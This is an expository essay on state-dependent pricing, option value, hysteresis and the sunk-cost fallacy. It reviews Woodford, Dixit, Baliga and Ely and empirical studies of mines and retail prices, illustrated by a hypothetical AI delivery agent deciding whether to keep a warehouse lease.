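An agent that handles parcels every day would know at least something about its reserve warehouse between looks. It might notice half-empty weeks without knowing what they imply for the figure. Woodford's *Information-Constrained State-Dependent Pricing* (2008) models a firm with this sort of vague awareness. A full review costs a fixed sum and reveals everything, as in the clock model. Between reviews, the firm can buy a rough signal of its gap at a price of θ per unit of information. Information is measured as in Claude Shannon's 1948 theory, by how much a signal reduces uncertainty. For example, the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds carries one bit.

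What signal should the firm buy? Woodford (2008), in *Inattention as a Source of Randomized Discrete Adjustment*, an unfinished draft, works this out for a single decision. The best signal is a bare yes or no to the question of whether to review now. A finer signal would cost more and lead to the same two actions. The firm's whole policy is then a curve, Λ(x), that gives the chance of a yes at each gap x. This is an adjustment hazard that depends on the gap, and it satisfies

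Λ(x)/(1 − Λ(x)) = Λ̄/(1 − Λ̄) × exp(L(x)/θ)

Here L(x) is the net gain from a review when the gap is x, and Λ̄ is the average chance of a review over all the gaps the firm thinks possible. The left side is the odds of a review. They equal the odds implied by Λ̄ when a review would just break even, and they increase with L(x). When θ is high, the odds respond less to the gain.

For the warehouse, suppose a review costs 3 and saves one week's loss, so that L(x) = 0.02x² − 3 and the break-even gap is 12.25. Suppose also that the agent reviews one week in five on average. The table gives the chance of a review at different gaps.

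| Gap | θ = 0.1 | θ = 1 | θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1% | 16% |
| 10 | 0% | 8% | 18% |
| 12.25 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 15 | 100% | 53% | 23% |
| 20 | 100% | 97% | 29% |

When information is easy to get, the agent comes close to having a sharp trigger, reviewing a figure only when its error passes a threshold. When information is hard to get, the agent reviews almost at random, and is less than twice as likely to review a figure that is off by 20 as one that is exactly right.

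Woodford proves that a sharp trigger is never optimal when information has a cost. Near the break-even gap the agent is nearly indifferent, so telling 12.2 from 12.3 takes information and gains almost nothing. As the chance of a false alarm approaches zero, the information needed to reduce it a little further grows without limit, while a false alarm never wastes more than the 3 that a review costs. The agent therefore accepts some false alarms, and sometimes reviews even a perfectly accurate figure.

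In the dynamic paper, the firm makes this decision every month, and its expectations about its own gap now follow from its past policy. When θ is zero, Woodford recovers the Ss rule. As θ grows without limit, the hazard approaches a constant, and the firm reviews at purely random times. Economists call this limiting case the Calvo model, after Guillermo Calvo, who used it in 1983 because it simplified the mathematics.

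Purely random timing does poorly in the earlier comparison. If the delivery agent reset at random, every six weeks on average, its mean squared gap would be 150, twice that of the clock and six times that of the trigger. An optimising firm can still choose random timing in Woodford's model because the firm must pay the same θ to recall when it last reviewed its price as to learn anything about the market. Woodford points out that if memory were free, very expensive information would lead to reviews at fixed intervals, as in the models of Caballero and Reis.

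A program can attach a date to a stored figure and read it back with very little computation, so this assumption looks easy for software to avoid. Woodford argues that, for firms, good clocks don't help a manager who isn't attending to them. An agent may be in a similar position if it stores "100" with no date, or if nothing in its procedure makes it check the date before using the figure. This is an inference from the model, not a finding about any AI system. But it suggests an easy improvement, because moving from random timing to a clock halves the mean squared error without any new information about the warehouse.

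Woodford chose his preferred calibration of the firm's version to match the frequency and sizes of actual price changes. In it, a review costs half a month's revenue and θ is 5 months' revenue per nat of information (about 1.44 bits). Information is expensive at that rate, but the firm buys very little. It spends about 2 per cent of its revenue on deciding when to review, and it uses under 1 per cent of the information that a perfect decision would take. Woodford interprets θ as the cost of getting a manager's attention after the staff have digested the data.

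At that θ the hazard is nearly flat over most of the gaps the firm encounters, so the Calvo model describes the firm's ordinary behaviour fairly well. Prices in the calibrated economy are only about 20 per cent more flexible than in a Calvo model with the same frequency of change. But after a large shock nearly all firms review at once, because even an inattentive firm notices something dramatic. The hazard also rises faster for prices that are too low than for prices that are too high, because underpricing loses the firm more than overpricing by the same amount.

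A smooth hazard can also arise without inattention. Suppose the delivery agent sees its gap perfectly, but the cost of a revision varies with the load on its servers and is equally likely to take any value between 2 and 4. The agent then revises a quarter of the time when a revision would gain 2.5, and half the time when it would gain 3. Lee (2026), in *The Convex Origin of Fixed Costs*, proves that any spread in a fixed cost, however small, turns the sharp trigger into a smooth curve, and that only a cost that is known exactly and never varies gives the Ss rule. His estimates from price data place the economy between the Calvo model and a pure menu-cost model.

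Woodford grants that his model matches one with a particular pattern of random revision costs, but objects that such models usually assume, without good reason, that the cost is drawn afresh and independently each period. Lee answers that a firm never knows in advance how much staff time a price change will take. Data on the timing of changes alone can't distinguish the two explanations, since both can produce the same curve. The distinction matters to someone who wants the delivery agent to keep better figures, because making the forecasts easier to rerun would do little if the agent doesn't notice its gap, and a better daily signal would do nothing if it already does.

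## Why would an agent keep a means after the reason for it has gone?

Suppose the delivery agent knows that the reserve warehouse is now worth 48 a week and costs 60 a week to run, and keeps it anyway. Keeping something that currently loses money can be the best decision when changing course is expensive and the future is uncertain. To an outsider, though, this agent looks just like the one that stored a value of 100 in spring and never checked again.

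Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) gives the standard model of this case. A firm can sell one unit of a product each year at a price P that it can't influence. Running the business costs w a year. Entering the market costs k, which the firm can never recover (a *sunk cost*). Leaving costs l, perhaps in severance pay, and a firm that leaves must pay k again to return. The price wanders much as the warehouse's worth did, except that its steps are proportional to its level, so σ is now a percentage.

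In Dixit's central case, the running cost w is 1 a year, the entry cost k is 4, the exit cost l is 0, the interest rate is 2.5 per cent a year and volatility is 10 per cent a year. If the price never moved, the firm should enter at any price above 1.1, which covers the running cost plus the 0.1 a year in interest that the 4 could have earned, and leave at any price below 1. When the price fluctuates, the firm enters only once the price reaches 1.4667 and leaves only once it falls to 0.7657. It stays out at prices 40 per cent above its running cost, and once in the market it tolerates losses of almost a quarter of that cost every year.

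### Where the two triggers come from

An option is the right, but not the duty, to do something later. Dixit treats an idle firm and an active firm as two assets, each of which includes an option to turn into the other. The idle firm earns nothing, so its whole value is the option to enter. The active firm is worth the profits it would make if it stayed forever, plus the option to leave. The price P has no trend, so its expected future value is today's price, and the expected profit is P − 1 a year. At 2.5 per cent interest, 1 a year forever is worth 40, so those profits are worth 40(P − 1).

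The options take a little more work. An option pays nothing while the firm holds it, so its value must grow by 2.5 per cent a year on average to be worth holding. When a price moves in proportional steps, P raised to the power n grows on average by a fraction ½σ²n(n − 1) a year, for the same reason that the squared gap grew in the menu-cost derivation. With σ at 0.1, this fraction is 2.5 per cent when n(n − 1) = 5, so n is either 2.79 or −1.79. The option to enter is worthless when the price is near zero, so it takes the positive power. The option to leave is worthless when the price is very high, so it takes the negative one:

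Idle firm: b × P^2.79

Active firm: 40(P − 1) + a × P^(−1.79)

That leaves a, b and the two triggers unknown. Applying the menu-cost model's value matching and smooth pasting at each trigger gives four equations. The active firm must be worth k more than the idle one at the entry trigger and l less at the exit trigger, and at both triggers the two values must be rising equally fast. Solving the equations gives a = 7.68, b = 6.36 and Dixit's triggers.

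| Price | Value of idle firm | Value of active firm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7657 | 3.02 | 3.02 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 3.41 | 3.46 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 6.36 | 7.68 | 1.32 |
| 1.1 | 8.30 | 10.48 | 2.17 |
| 1.4667 | 18.54 | 22.54 | 4.00 |

If the price were constant, a firm would enter at 1.1. When the price varies, entering at 1.1 costs 4 and adds only 2.17 to the firm's value. At a price of 0.8, an active firm loses 0.2 a year but is still worth slightly more than an idle one, so it stays open until that difference is gone.

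### What the firm pays to keep

An active firm accepts a loss at 0.8 to keep its place in the market. In a simpler case, the price is 0.9, and a year from now it will jump to either 1.3 or 0.5, with equal chances, and stay there. If the firm leaves today and the price goes to 1.3, it will have to pay 4 to come back. If it stays for the year, it loses 0.1 and can then leave at no cost if the price goes to 0.5. Staying therefore costs 0.1 and has a half chance of saving 4, an expected saving worth about 1.95 today. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open while the future is uncertain *option value*.

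Waiting has value for the idle firm too, because it can find out whether the price will fall before it spends money it can't get back. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982), Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel showed that the rule "invest if benefits exceed costs" leaves out this value when an investment can never be undone. At Dixit's interest rate and volatility, a firm that could never leave should wait until the benefits are 1.56 times the costs, which means a price of 1.71. Dixit's firm enters at 1.4667 because it can leave again if things go badly.

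In *Investment and Hysteresis* (1992), Dixit used this reasoning to explain why firms stay in business for long periods while absorbing operating losses. He concluded that "a great deal of inertia is optimal" under uncertainty. In his 1989 central case, a firm whose price has just fallen to its running cost has an even chance of still being in business twelve years later. (Mines that open and close as metal prices change are a common test of the theory, and the next section takes them up.)

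### One price, two answers

Suppose the price goes from 1.0 to 1.5, back to 1.0, then to 0.8 and 0.76. One firm starts idle and another starts active.

| Price | Firm that starts idle | Firm that starts active |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | stays out | stays in and breaks even |
| 1.5 | pays 4 and enters | stays in, earning 0.5 a year |
| 1.0 | stays in and breaks even | stays in and breaks even |
| 0.8 | stays in, losing 0.2 a year | stays in, losing 0.2 a year |
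| 0.76 | leaves | leaves |

The first firm is out of the market when the price is first 1.0 and in it when the price returns to 1.0, although only the firm's history has changed. If the price now climbed back to 1.0, both firms would be out. This is *hysteresis*, an effect that doesn't reverse when its cause does. Today's price alone isn't enough to tell whether either firm is operating.

The delivery agent faces the same choice with its lease. Suppose the warehouse costs 60 a week to run, and fitting it out (racking, software, trained staff) costs as much as four years of running it, or 12,480, which the company cannot recover. Suppose too that the delivery business has calmed down, so the warehouse's worth moves by only about 10 per cent a year. Dixit's triggers, multiplied by 60, are 88 a week for taking the warehouse and about 46 for giving it up. The agent passes up the warehouse at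 60, takes it at 90, and keeps it when its worth drops back to 60. At 48 the company loses 12 a week, but the agent still keeps the lease, because fitting out another warehouse later would cost as much as twenty years of such losses.

The model comes from the economics of firms, and applying it to a software agent is an inference. That application also requires the warehouse's worth to be something like a price that the agent can observe without effort, an assumption the previous section dropped.

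### Small costs and calm markets

Four years' running costs is a lot to pay for entry, so Dixit also solved the equations for smaller costs and less volatile prices, and found that the triggers stay surprisingly far apart.

| Change to the central case | Triggers if the price never moved | Enter | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None: k = 4, σ = 10 per cent | 1.10 and 1.00 | 1.47 | 0.77 |
| Entry cost ten times smaller: k = 0.4 | 1.01 and 1.00 | 1.17 | 0.87 |
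| Volatility four times lower: σ = 2.5 per cent | 1.10 and 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.91 |
| Very large entry cost | no limit and 1.00 | no limit | 0.64 |

When sunk costs are small, each trigger lies away from the running cost by a fraction of roughly

(3σ²(k + l)/(4w))^(1/3)

For k = 0.4 this gives 14 per cent, close to the exact answers of 17 per cent above and 13 per cent below. The menu-cost band had a fourth root instead of a cube root because its loss grew with the square of the gap. Here the loss from being in the market at the wrong time grows in proportion to the gap, so the yearly loss at a price of 0.8 is twice the loss at 0.9. The band still opens up quickly with a cube root, since cutting the sunk cost a thousandfold narrows it only tenfold. Dixit made the general point in his 1991 paper on approximations that hysteresis matters even when very little of a decision is irreversible.

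The last row of the table shows that as the cost of re-entry rises, the firm waits longer before it leaves, but its exit trigger never falls below 0.64, a price at which it would leave even if it could never come back. So if leaving is free, no re-entry cost could justify keeping the warehouse once its worth had fallen below about 38 a week. An observer can check this without knowing the re-entry cost. The limit is sensitive to volatility, though. In the earlier examples the worth moved by 5 a week from a starting value of 100, which is about 36 per cent a year, and at that rate the limit drops to about 14.

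### Losses that pass and prizes that can be won only once

Dixit's price follows a random walk, so after each change it stays at its new level until the next one. Many real losses are temporary. A warehouse might be half-empty because a big customer is on strike for a month, or because the customer has moved to another city.

Baldwin (1989) objected that earlier studies had assumed that firms believe in some fixed process of this kind. In *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* he analysed a much broader class of processes, including the case where the firm's beliefs match how the price actually behaves. He found that the band still tends to widen as sunk costs grow, but that the effect of greater volatility depends on the process.

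Volatility's effect on the gap between the entry and exit prices depends on how the price moves over time. Suppose each year's price is drawn independently from the same distribution. The benefit of being in the market next year instead of out of it is then a constant, D. The firm enters if P − w + D is at least k and leaves if it is below −l, so the two trigger prices are k + l apart however volatile the draws are. In Dixit's model, by contrast, volatility pushes the triggers apart. With the central case's costs, the gap is 4 for independent draws and 0.70 for the random walk.

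Those two distances also fit Baldwin's finding that more persistent shocks narrow the band for marginal firms and make well-entrenched firms more likely to leave. If prices are drawn independently each year, a bad year doesn't help predict the next one, so the firm should leave only if a single year's loss exceeds the cost of coming back. If a bad price is likely to last, the losses accumulate and leaving makes sense much sooner. The agent that knows the warehouse is worth 48 therefore also needs a belief about how long the drop will last, and that belief can go out of date too.

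Option value can also make a firm leave *early*. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, modelled a firm that pays for research until it makes a discovery, then sells the patent. The discovery comes at a random time, and the patent's value fluctuates with the market. In her main example, the research breaks even when the patent is worth 1.00. With the same costs, volatility and interest rate, a firm in Dixit's model would leave at 0.80, but Weeds's firm stops at 1.06, while its research is still profitable on average.

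The firm can make the discovery only once, so pausing research while patents are worth little preserves its chance to succeed when they are worth more. This raises the patent values at which the firm starts and stops research. It starts only when the patent is worth 2.36, compared with 1.31 in Dixit's model. When the set-up cost is large enough, the firm is again reluctant to stop and does so only below 1.00. When discovery is very unlikely in any given year, the model reduces to Dixit's.

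A delivery agent looking for a buyer for a building its company owns is in a similar position. Finding a buyer during a slump would end the search at a poor price, so the agent might sensibly stop looking even while buyers are offering slightly more than the building is worth to the company. An observer could easily mistake this for carelessness.

### An agent that is never mistaken

Dixit's firm sees the price at every moment and always knows what staying in the market and leaving it are worth. It operates at a loss for years, yet its valuation is never wrong. Persistence alone therefore doesn't show that an agent is working from a stale valuation.

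Suppose three agents each hold a lease on a warehouse worth 48 a week. The informed agent knows the current value and keeps the lease because taking it again later would cost 12,480. The forgetful agent remembers the value as 100, so it believes the lease is a bargain. The stubborn agent also knows the current value, but it keeps the lease because giving it up would mean the company had spent 12,480 for nothing. As long as the value stays between 46 and 60, all three keep the lease.

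They part ways if the worth falls further. The informed agent leaves at 46, and the forgetful one would stay at 30 or at 5, until something made it look. But an observer who wants to use this needs to know where the informed agent's trigger is, which takes an estimate of the re-entry cost, the volatility and the persistence of shocks. People outside a company rarely have all of these. (AI researchers have also built a reluctance to change course into planning agents on purpose, which a later section covers.)

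High switching costs also reduce the loss from not rechecking a valuation. Suppose the worth is 100 and the agent uses its figure only to decide whether to keep the lease. Looking again would change its decision only if the worth had fallen below 46. At 10 per cent volatility, the chance of that happening within ten years is about 2 per cent. An agent that didn't look for several years would lose the company almost nothing, because an informed agent would almost certainly have made the same choice every week.

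### Money already spent

The stubborn agent commits the *sunk-cost fallacy* by letting money it can't recover influence its decision about whether to go on. People also call this error the Concorde fallacy (IESE, 2025), after the airliner that Britain and France kept paying for as evidence grew that it could never make a profit.

The hysteresis of Dixit's firm comes from sunk costs, but the entry cost that keeps it in the market is the one it would have to pay *in future* to return, so it isn't making the same mistake. Suppose two firms face a price of 0.8, and one paid 4 to enter while the other inherited its business for free. If both would have to pay 4 to return, both stay until the price falls to 0.7657. If a change in the law let them return for nothing, both would leave at any price below 1, even though the first had paid 4 to enter.

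Forgetting makes it harder to say what counts as a fallacy. Baliga and Ely (2011), in *Mnemonomics*, consider an investor who estimates what a project will be worth, pays to start it, and later learns what it will cost to finish. An investor with full memory ignores the starting cost and finishes whenever the cost of finishing is below the project's value. But if the investor remembers the starting cost and has forgotten the value, the starting cost is evidence of that value, because an investor pays a lot to start only when the project looks very good.

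In an invented example, projects are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, finishing costs 50 on average, and the investor expects to finish whatever it starts. If starting costs 10, it starts only projects worth at least 60, which are worth 80 on average. If starting costs 30, it starts only those worth at least 80, which average 90. An investor that has forgotten the value should therefore be willing to pay up to 80 to finish a project that cost 10 to start, and up to 90 for one that cost 30. Baliga and Ely prove that this pattern holds generally when starting costs and values are unrelated. The pattern can reverse if a high starting cost is a sign that later costs will be high too. They cite a survey in which petroleum geologists were less willing to continue exploring when a project had already drilled more dry wells.

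Baliga and Ely also tested the idea on people. Participants learned a project's profit and the cost of starting it, and later the cost of completing it. When they could see all the numbers, a high starting cost made them less likely to finish. But when they had to remember the profit, they were roughly 20 to 30 per cent more likely to finish a project that had been expensive to start than one that had been cheap. Baliga and Ely claim only partial support for their theory, because it doesn't explain the behaviour of participants who could see all the numbers.

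This matters for stored valuations because an agent's records may well include the 12,480 the company paid but not the reasoning behind it. The agent can sensibly infer that the warehouse must have been worth a lot. In Baliga and Ely's model, the value doesn't change between the start and the finish, so evidence about the old value is also evidence about the current one. But the warehouse's value drifts, so what the company paid shows what somebody believed at the time and becomes a poorer guide each year.

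Baliga and Ely point out that expensive projects will tend to survive longer even if every manager ignores past costs, because firms start them only when they expect a lot from them. To detect the fallacy in business records, a researcher therefore needs costs that differ for reasons unrelated to the projects' prospects. Marius Guenzel, a finance professor, found such differences in company takeovers, according to Knowledge @ Wharton's *How sunk costs affect firms’ investment decisions*. In some takeovers the buyer pays with a fixed number of its own shares, so the price in dollars depends on how the share price moves before the deal closes.

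Guenzel studied 558 acquisitions from 1980 to 2016. When such movements made the purchase more expensive, the buyer was 8 to 9 per cent less likely to sell the business later. He found no such effect in deals where the dollar price was fixed in advance, which suggests that the amount paid caused the effect. The effect was concentrated in the years when the chief executive who made the purchase was still in charge. Laboratory evidence is less consistent, although participants in a pre-registered experiment in *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* persisted more after they had put effort into a task.

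### Make leaving free

Making it free to switch separates the three agents. Suppose the landlord lets the agent hand back the warehouse at any time and take it back later, still fitted out, at no charge. Keeping the lease then protects no option, because the agent can have the warehouse whenever it wants. The informed agent therefore leaves as soon as the worth falls below the 60 a week that the warehouse costs to run, and returns when it rises above 60. An agent that stays when the worth is 48 either has the wrong figure or is counting money already spent.

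If we then give the agent the correct figure of 48, the forgetful one leaves and the stubborn one stays. An agent that had forgotten its valuation and was inferring it from the 12,480 would also leave, since it would have nothing left to infer.

For the test to work, switching has to be free or very nearly free. If returning cost a thousandth of the original 12,480, the cube-root formula would still give a band of about 3 per cent, so an informed agent might reasonably stay until the worth was about 58. A refund would also change when the agent should leave. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, find that a firm should make a fully reversible investment once the project's net cash flow covers the opportunity cost of the money. If the landlord would refund the whole 12,480, keeping the warehouse ties up money that could earn 312 a year, or 6 a week. An informed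 agent would then leave once the worth fell below 66.

The test also catches only some errors. A forgetful agent with 50 in memory would hand back the warehouse whether its true worth were 48 or 70, which would be right by luck at 48 but wrong at 70. The switch reveals a bad figure only when the figure and the true worth lie on opposite sides of 60, so an evaluator would need to try several running costs to find out how far off the figure is. And if the means uses up a one-time chance, as Weeds's research does, a sensible agent might leave while the means is still worth more than it costs, even when switching is free. In her example, a firm without sunk costs stops at 1.54.

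Such terms would be hard to arrange for a real company but easier in a simulated business, where an evaluator could give several copies of one agent the same history and change only the cost of returning. If the copies that could return for free kept the warehouse at 48 just as often as the others, option value couldn't be their reason for keeping it.

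## Do firms behave as these models say?

Gold mines are much like the warehouse lease. An owner can shut a mine and reopen it later, but both steps cost money. The price of gold is public, so the owner of a losing mine at least knows what its output would sell for. Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997 and recorded which were open each year.

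The gold price fell from about 470 dollars an ounce in 1988 to 330 in 1993, and the share of mines that owners had shut for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 per cent. The price then recovered through late 1995, but few mines reopened. With the gold price, costs and other conditions at their averages, a mine had a 91.5 per cent chance of being open if it had been open the year before, and a 16 per cent chance if it had been closed. Raising the gold price by 10 dollars increased those chances only to 92.8 and 18.3 per cent.

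Dixit's two triggers would produce this pattern, but so would owners who had abandoned mines for good while still listing them as closed. The pattern survived, however, when Moel and Tufano dropped 46 mines that had produced nothing for at least two years. Owners who never reconsidered would also leave their mines as they were. Volatility is a partial test of this second explanation, because a firm in Dixit's model waits longer to change course when prices are more volatile, while an owner who never reconsiders would not respond to volatility. When the volatility of gold rose by one standard deviation, the chance that an open mine stayed open rose from 91.5 to 94 per cent. Dixit's model predicts a rise, but this one is small, and Moel and Tufano found no statistically significant effect for closed mines.

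The data are weakest on the cost of closing and reopening a mine, which is central to the theory. Moel and Tufano used construction costs as a proxy, but they had these for only about half the mines, and the proxy did not predict which mines were open. Owners also considered factors that a model of a single mine leaves out. A mine was more likely to stay open when its owner's other mines were cheap to run, even if those mines were in a different state or province and so unlikely to share a processing plant. Moel and Tufano suspect that this reflects how companies allocate capital.

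Studies of new investment are harder to reconcile with Dixit's model. In that model, a firm requires a higher price before entering when prices are more volatile, but Slade (2018) found that greater uncertainty encouraged investment in copper mines and lowered the price thresholds for many of them. Decaire, Gilje and Taillard (2020), in *Real Option Exercise*, found that a firm's decisions about individual projects were explained as well by what its peers had done as by volatility. The evidence that past decisions persist is therefore much better than the evidence that firms compute the triggers.

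### What a new price costs

Menu-cost models require a cost large enough to matter, but as late as 1991 the economist Alan Blinder wrote that there were no data on its size. *The Magnitude of Menu Costs* (Levy, Bergen and colleagues, 1997) uses stopwatch studies of five American supermarket chains. Staff printed new shelf tags, swapped them for the old ones, checked them and corrected mistakes. In four of the chains, this cost the average store $105,887 a year, or 52 cents per price change. A store made almost 4,000 changes a week, and the annual cost equalled 0.70 per cent of revenue and 35 per cent of the net margin.

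The studies came from a company that sold electronic shelf labels and so stood to gain from high figures. Levy and colleagues answer that the chains' managers found the results similar to their own. Levy and colleagues also left out the items most open to exaggeration, such as lost goodwill.

The fifth chain operated under a state law that required a price tag on every item, which raised its cost to 1.33 dollars per price change. It changed the prices of 6.3 per cent of its products in a week, against 15.7 per cent at the other chains. In the menu-cost formula, the average wait between price changes grows with the square root of the cost of a change, so a cost 2.6 times as high should make changes 1.6 times as rare. They were actually 2.5 times as rare. One chain in one state is too little evidence to test the square-root relationship, but the difference is in the predicted direction.

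A comparison inside the fifth chain points the same way. The law exempted 400 of its products, and the chain changed 21 per cent of those prices each week, over three times the rate for the rest. (If the chain could choose which products to exempt, it would have chosen the ones whose prices it expected to change most, and that would exaggerate the difference.)

Stores also left some known errors alone. At the four ordinary chains, suppliers raised the cost of 800 to 1,000 products in a typical week, and the stores did not immediately pass on 20 to 30 per cent of those increases. Levy and colleagues conclude that the menu cost made the new labels unprofitable, which in these models means that the gaps for those products were inside the band.

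For a manufacturer, new labels can cost less than the rest of a price change. Zbaracki, Ritson and colleagues (2004), in *Managerial and Customer Costs of Price Adjustment*, spent more than 720 hours inside one American firm that sells 8,000 products for maintaining machinery. They recorded interviews, sat in on pricing meetings and calculated what everyone's time cost in 1997.

| Cost of changing prices, 1997 | Dollars | Share of total |
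|---|---|---|
| Printing and sending out price lists | 43,380 | 4% |
| Gathering information and deciding | 280,150 | 23% |
| Explaining prices to customers and negotiating | 892,915 | 73% |

Zbaracki and colleagues put the total cost of changing prices at 1.22 per cent of revenue. Combined with their dollar estimate, that implies revenue of about 100 million dollars, but they describe the company as a one-billion-dollar firm, so the percentage needs some caution.

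Gathering information and deciding on a price are closer to the observation cost than to the revision cost, and at this firm they cost more than six times as much as the price lists. The firm did this work once a year, in a "pricing season" that ran from late July or early August to around November, and the new list prices took effect in January. It kept to this cycle even when it had strong reasons to change a price in between and could have done so at almost no printing cost.

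Many of the managerial and customer costs also grew faster than the size of the price change. For the kettle shop, a cost like that favoured many small price changes. The manufacturer changed its prices only once a year, which suggests that it also faced a large fixed cost.

Like a firm, an AI agent revising a stored valuation would presumably have to gather information and make a decision, but it would face customer costs only if other people or programs had to accept the new figure.

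### Looking more often than changing

Several central banks have asked firms how often they review the price of their main product, "without necessarily changing it", and how often they change it. Alvarez and colleagues compared the answers.

| | Median reviews a year | Median changes a year | Firms reviewing at least four times a year | Firms changing at least four times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
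| Euro area | 2.7 | 1 | 43% | 14% |
| Canada | 12 | 4 | 78% | 44% |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 2 | 52% | 35% |
| United States | 2 | 1.4 | 40% | 15% |

Firms review their prices at intervals and often leave them unchanged, so neither the menu-cost model nor the costly-observation model fits these answers on its own.

Alvarez and colleagues are far more confident about whether firms review prices more often than they change them than about how often they do either. Most questionnaires offered a few broad choices such as yearly, quarterly or monthly, so the median can jump from one choice to the next when only a few firms answer differently. In a British survey from 1995, the median firm reviewed its price 12 times a year, yet 46 per cent reviewed theirs four times or fewer. The American survey covered only about 200 firms. German firms chose their review frequency from a list, but for price changes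 they reported whether they had changed the price in each of the past 12 months. This difference in the questions probably explains why 19 per cent of German firms appear to change their price more often than they review it.

The Belgian and Spanish surveys asked about reviews and changes in the same way. In Belgium, 80 per cent of firms gave the same frequency for both, and so did 89 per cent of the Spanish firms that reviewed at least four times a year. Alvarez and colleagues conclude that the best estimate is between one and two reviews for each change.

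In their model, a firm reviews its price a little less than twice for every change if reviewing and changing cost the same. A ratio below two therefore suggests that reviewing costs firms about as much as changing, or more. The manufacturer's accounts fit this only if customer negotiation doesn't count as a cost of changing the price. If it does, changing cost that firm over three times as much as reviewing, and the model would predict more reviews per change than the surveys show. The accounts cover only one company, so they can't settle the matter.

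### Is there an edge to the band?

If a firm watches its gap and changes its price when the gap reaches a fixed trigger, the chance of a price change should start near zero just after a reset and rise as the price gets older. If its costs also have no trend, all its price changes should be the same size, because each one closes a gap of exactly x̄.

The evidence on American consumer prices that Alvarez and colleagues summarise does not fit these models, which predict few small price changes and a rising chance of a change as a price ages. Peter Klenow and Oleksiy Kryvtsov found that the average price change was about 10 per cent but that many were 5 per cent or less. They also found that the chance of a change stays flat as a price ages, while Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, working with similar data, found that it falls.

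The chance that a price changes may seem to fall as the price ages because the data mix different products. Suppose half the products in a shop have a 50 per cent chance of a new price each month, and the other half have a 5 per cent chance. In the first month, 27.5 per cent of all prices change. By the seventh month, nearly all the prices that have not yet changed belong to the second group, and only 6 per cent of them change, although no single product has become less likely to get a new price. After allowing for such differences, Klenow and Kryvtsov found that the chance stayed flat as prices aged, but Nakamura and Steinsson found that it still fell.

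Economists have modified the theory in several ways to better match how firms behave. Virgiliu Midrigan modelled shops that sell many products and find it cheaper to change several prices together than one at a time. If a kettle's price is wrong enough to be worth changing, the shop may as well correct a 2 per cent error in the toaster's price too. Michael Dotsey, Robert King and Alexander Wolman let the menu cost vary at random, so a firm makes a small correction when the cost happens to be low. The model with both observation and menu costs produces price changes of different sizes, and the chance of a change rises and falls in waves, but the model still rules out very small changes.

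Some of the small price changes may never have happened. Many data sets record a product's average price, which is revenue divided by quantity sold. If a shop charges 40 dollars for a kettle and 35 to trade customers, the average moves by a few cents whenever the mix of customers shifts, which looks like a tiny price change.

Cavallo, Lippi and Miyahara (2023), in *Large Shocks Travel Fast*, avoided this by using software that read food and drink prices off retailers' websites every day in seven countries. (Cavallo part-owns the company that supplied the data.) In most countries very few changes were tiny, and the sizes formed two humps, one for increases and one for cuts. A firm that reset at random times would make tiny changes more often than changes of any other size, because its gap is usually small.

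Cavallo and colleagues measure the spread in the sizes of price changes by their kurtosis, defined here as the average fourth power of the changes divided by the square of their average squared size. Kurtosis is 1 when all changes are the same size, 3 for a firm that resets at fixed intervals and 6 for a firm that resets at random. The delivery agents' mean squared errors at equal frequency (25, 75 and 150) were in the same proportions. When a target has no trend and every reset closes the whole gap, the average squared gap equals the kurtosis times the average squared change, divided by 6.

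Before 2022 the kurtosis of food price changes ranged from 2.1 in the United Kingdom to 2.9 in Spain, so shops' pricing errors were larger than a sharp trigger would produce and slightly smaller than a clock would. Putting each country's figures into the formula gives a typical error of about 8 per cent for a Dutch food price and 19 per cent for an American one. A sharp trigger with the same average size of price change would have given errors of about 5 and 13 per cent. These errors are inferred from the random-walk model, because Cavallo and colleagues observed prices but not the best prices.

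### When costs jumped

Economists had a rare chance to distinguish between the models during the energy shock of 2022, because firms on a fixed schedule and firms with a trigger behave almost identically when shocks are small. In the seven countries, retailers changed each food price 1.9 times a year before 2022 and 4.3 times a year in 2022 and 2023.

Cavallo and colleagues fitted a model only to the earlier, calm period. In the model, a firm's chance of changing its price rises smoothly with the gap. When they then added a cost shock that left the typical price about 20 per cent too low, the frequency of price changes jumped to about the level they had observed. If firms reset prices at random times, the frequency would by definition have stayed at 1.9. However, the model's prices catch up with costs faster than real ones did, perhaps because it leaves out firms' reluctance to move before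 their competitors.

A higher frequency alone doesn't prove that firms respond to their gaps. A firm that looks on a fixed schedule could read about energy prices, decide that its market had become more volatile and look more often. To separate the two explanations, economists need to know how large the gaps were and whether the firms with the largest ones were the ones that acted. Bunn, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Why inflation may respond faster to big shocks*, note that direct evidence on how firms change their pricing strategies in high inflation has been limited. Most researchers have instead inferred firms' behaviour from prices. For example, Petrella (2025), in *Inflation and price flexibility*, estimated both the gaps and the chance of acting at each gap from British consumer prices between 1996 and 2024.

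Gagliardone, Gertler and colleagues (2026), in *Micro and Macro Cost-Price Dynamics in Normal Times and During Inflation Surges*, used firms' costs to measure the gaps. They combined tax, payroll and production records for 4,974 Belgian manufacturers from 1999 to 2023. For each firm and quarter, they built a target price that gave equal weight to the firm's own costs and its competitors' prices, and compared it with the firm's price in the previous quarter.

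Firms were more likely to change their price the further it was from the right level, and the probability rose at an increasing rate as this gap grew. It rose more steeply when the price was too low than when it was too high. Even among firms whose price was almost exactly right, 18.8 per cent changed it in a given quarter. Firms that changed their price closed most of the gap. For each 1 per cent of gap, they changed it by 0.83 per cent before the pandemic and 0.92 per cent from 2020 onwards. Errors in measuring the gap push these figures down, so they are consistent with the full correction that a fixed cost implies.

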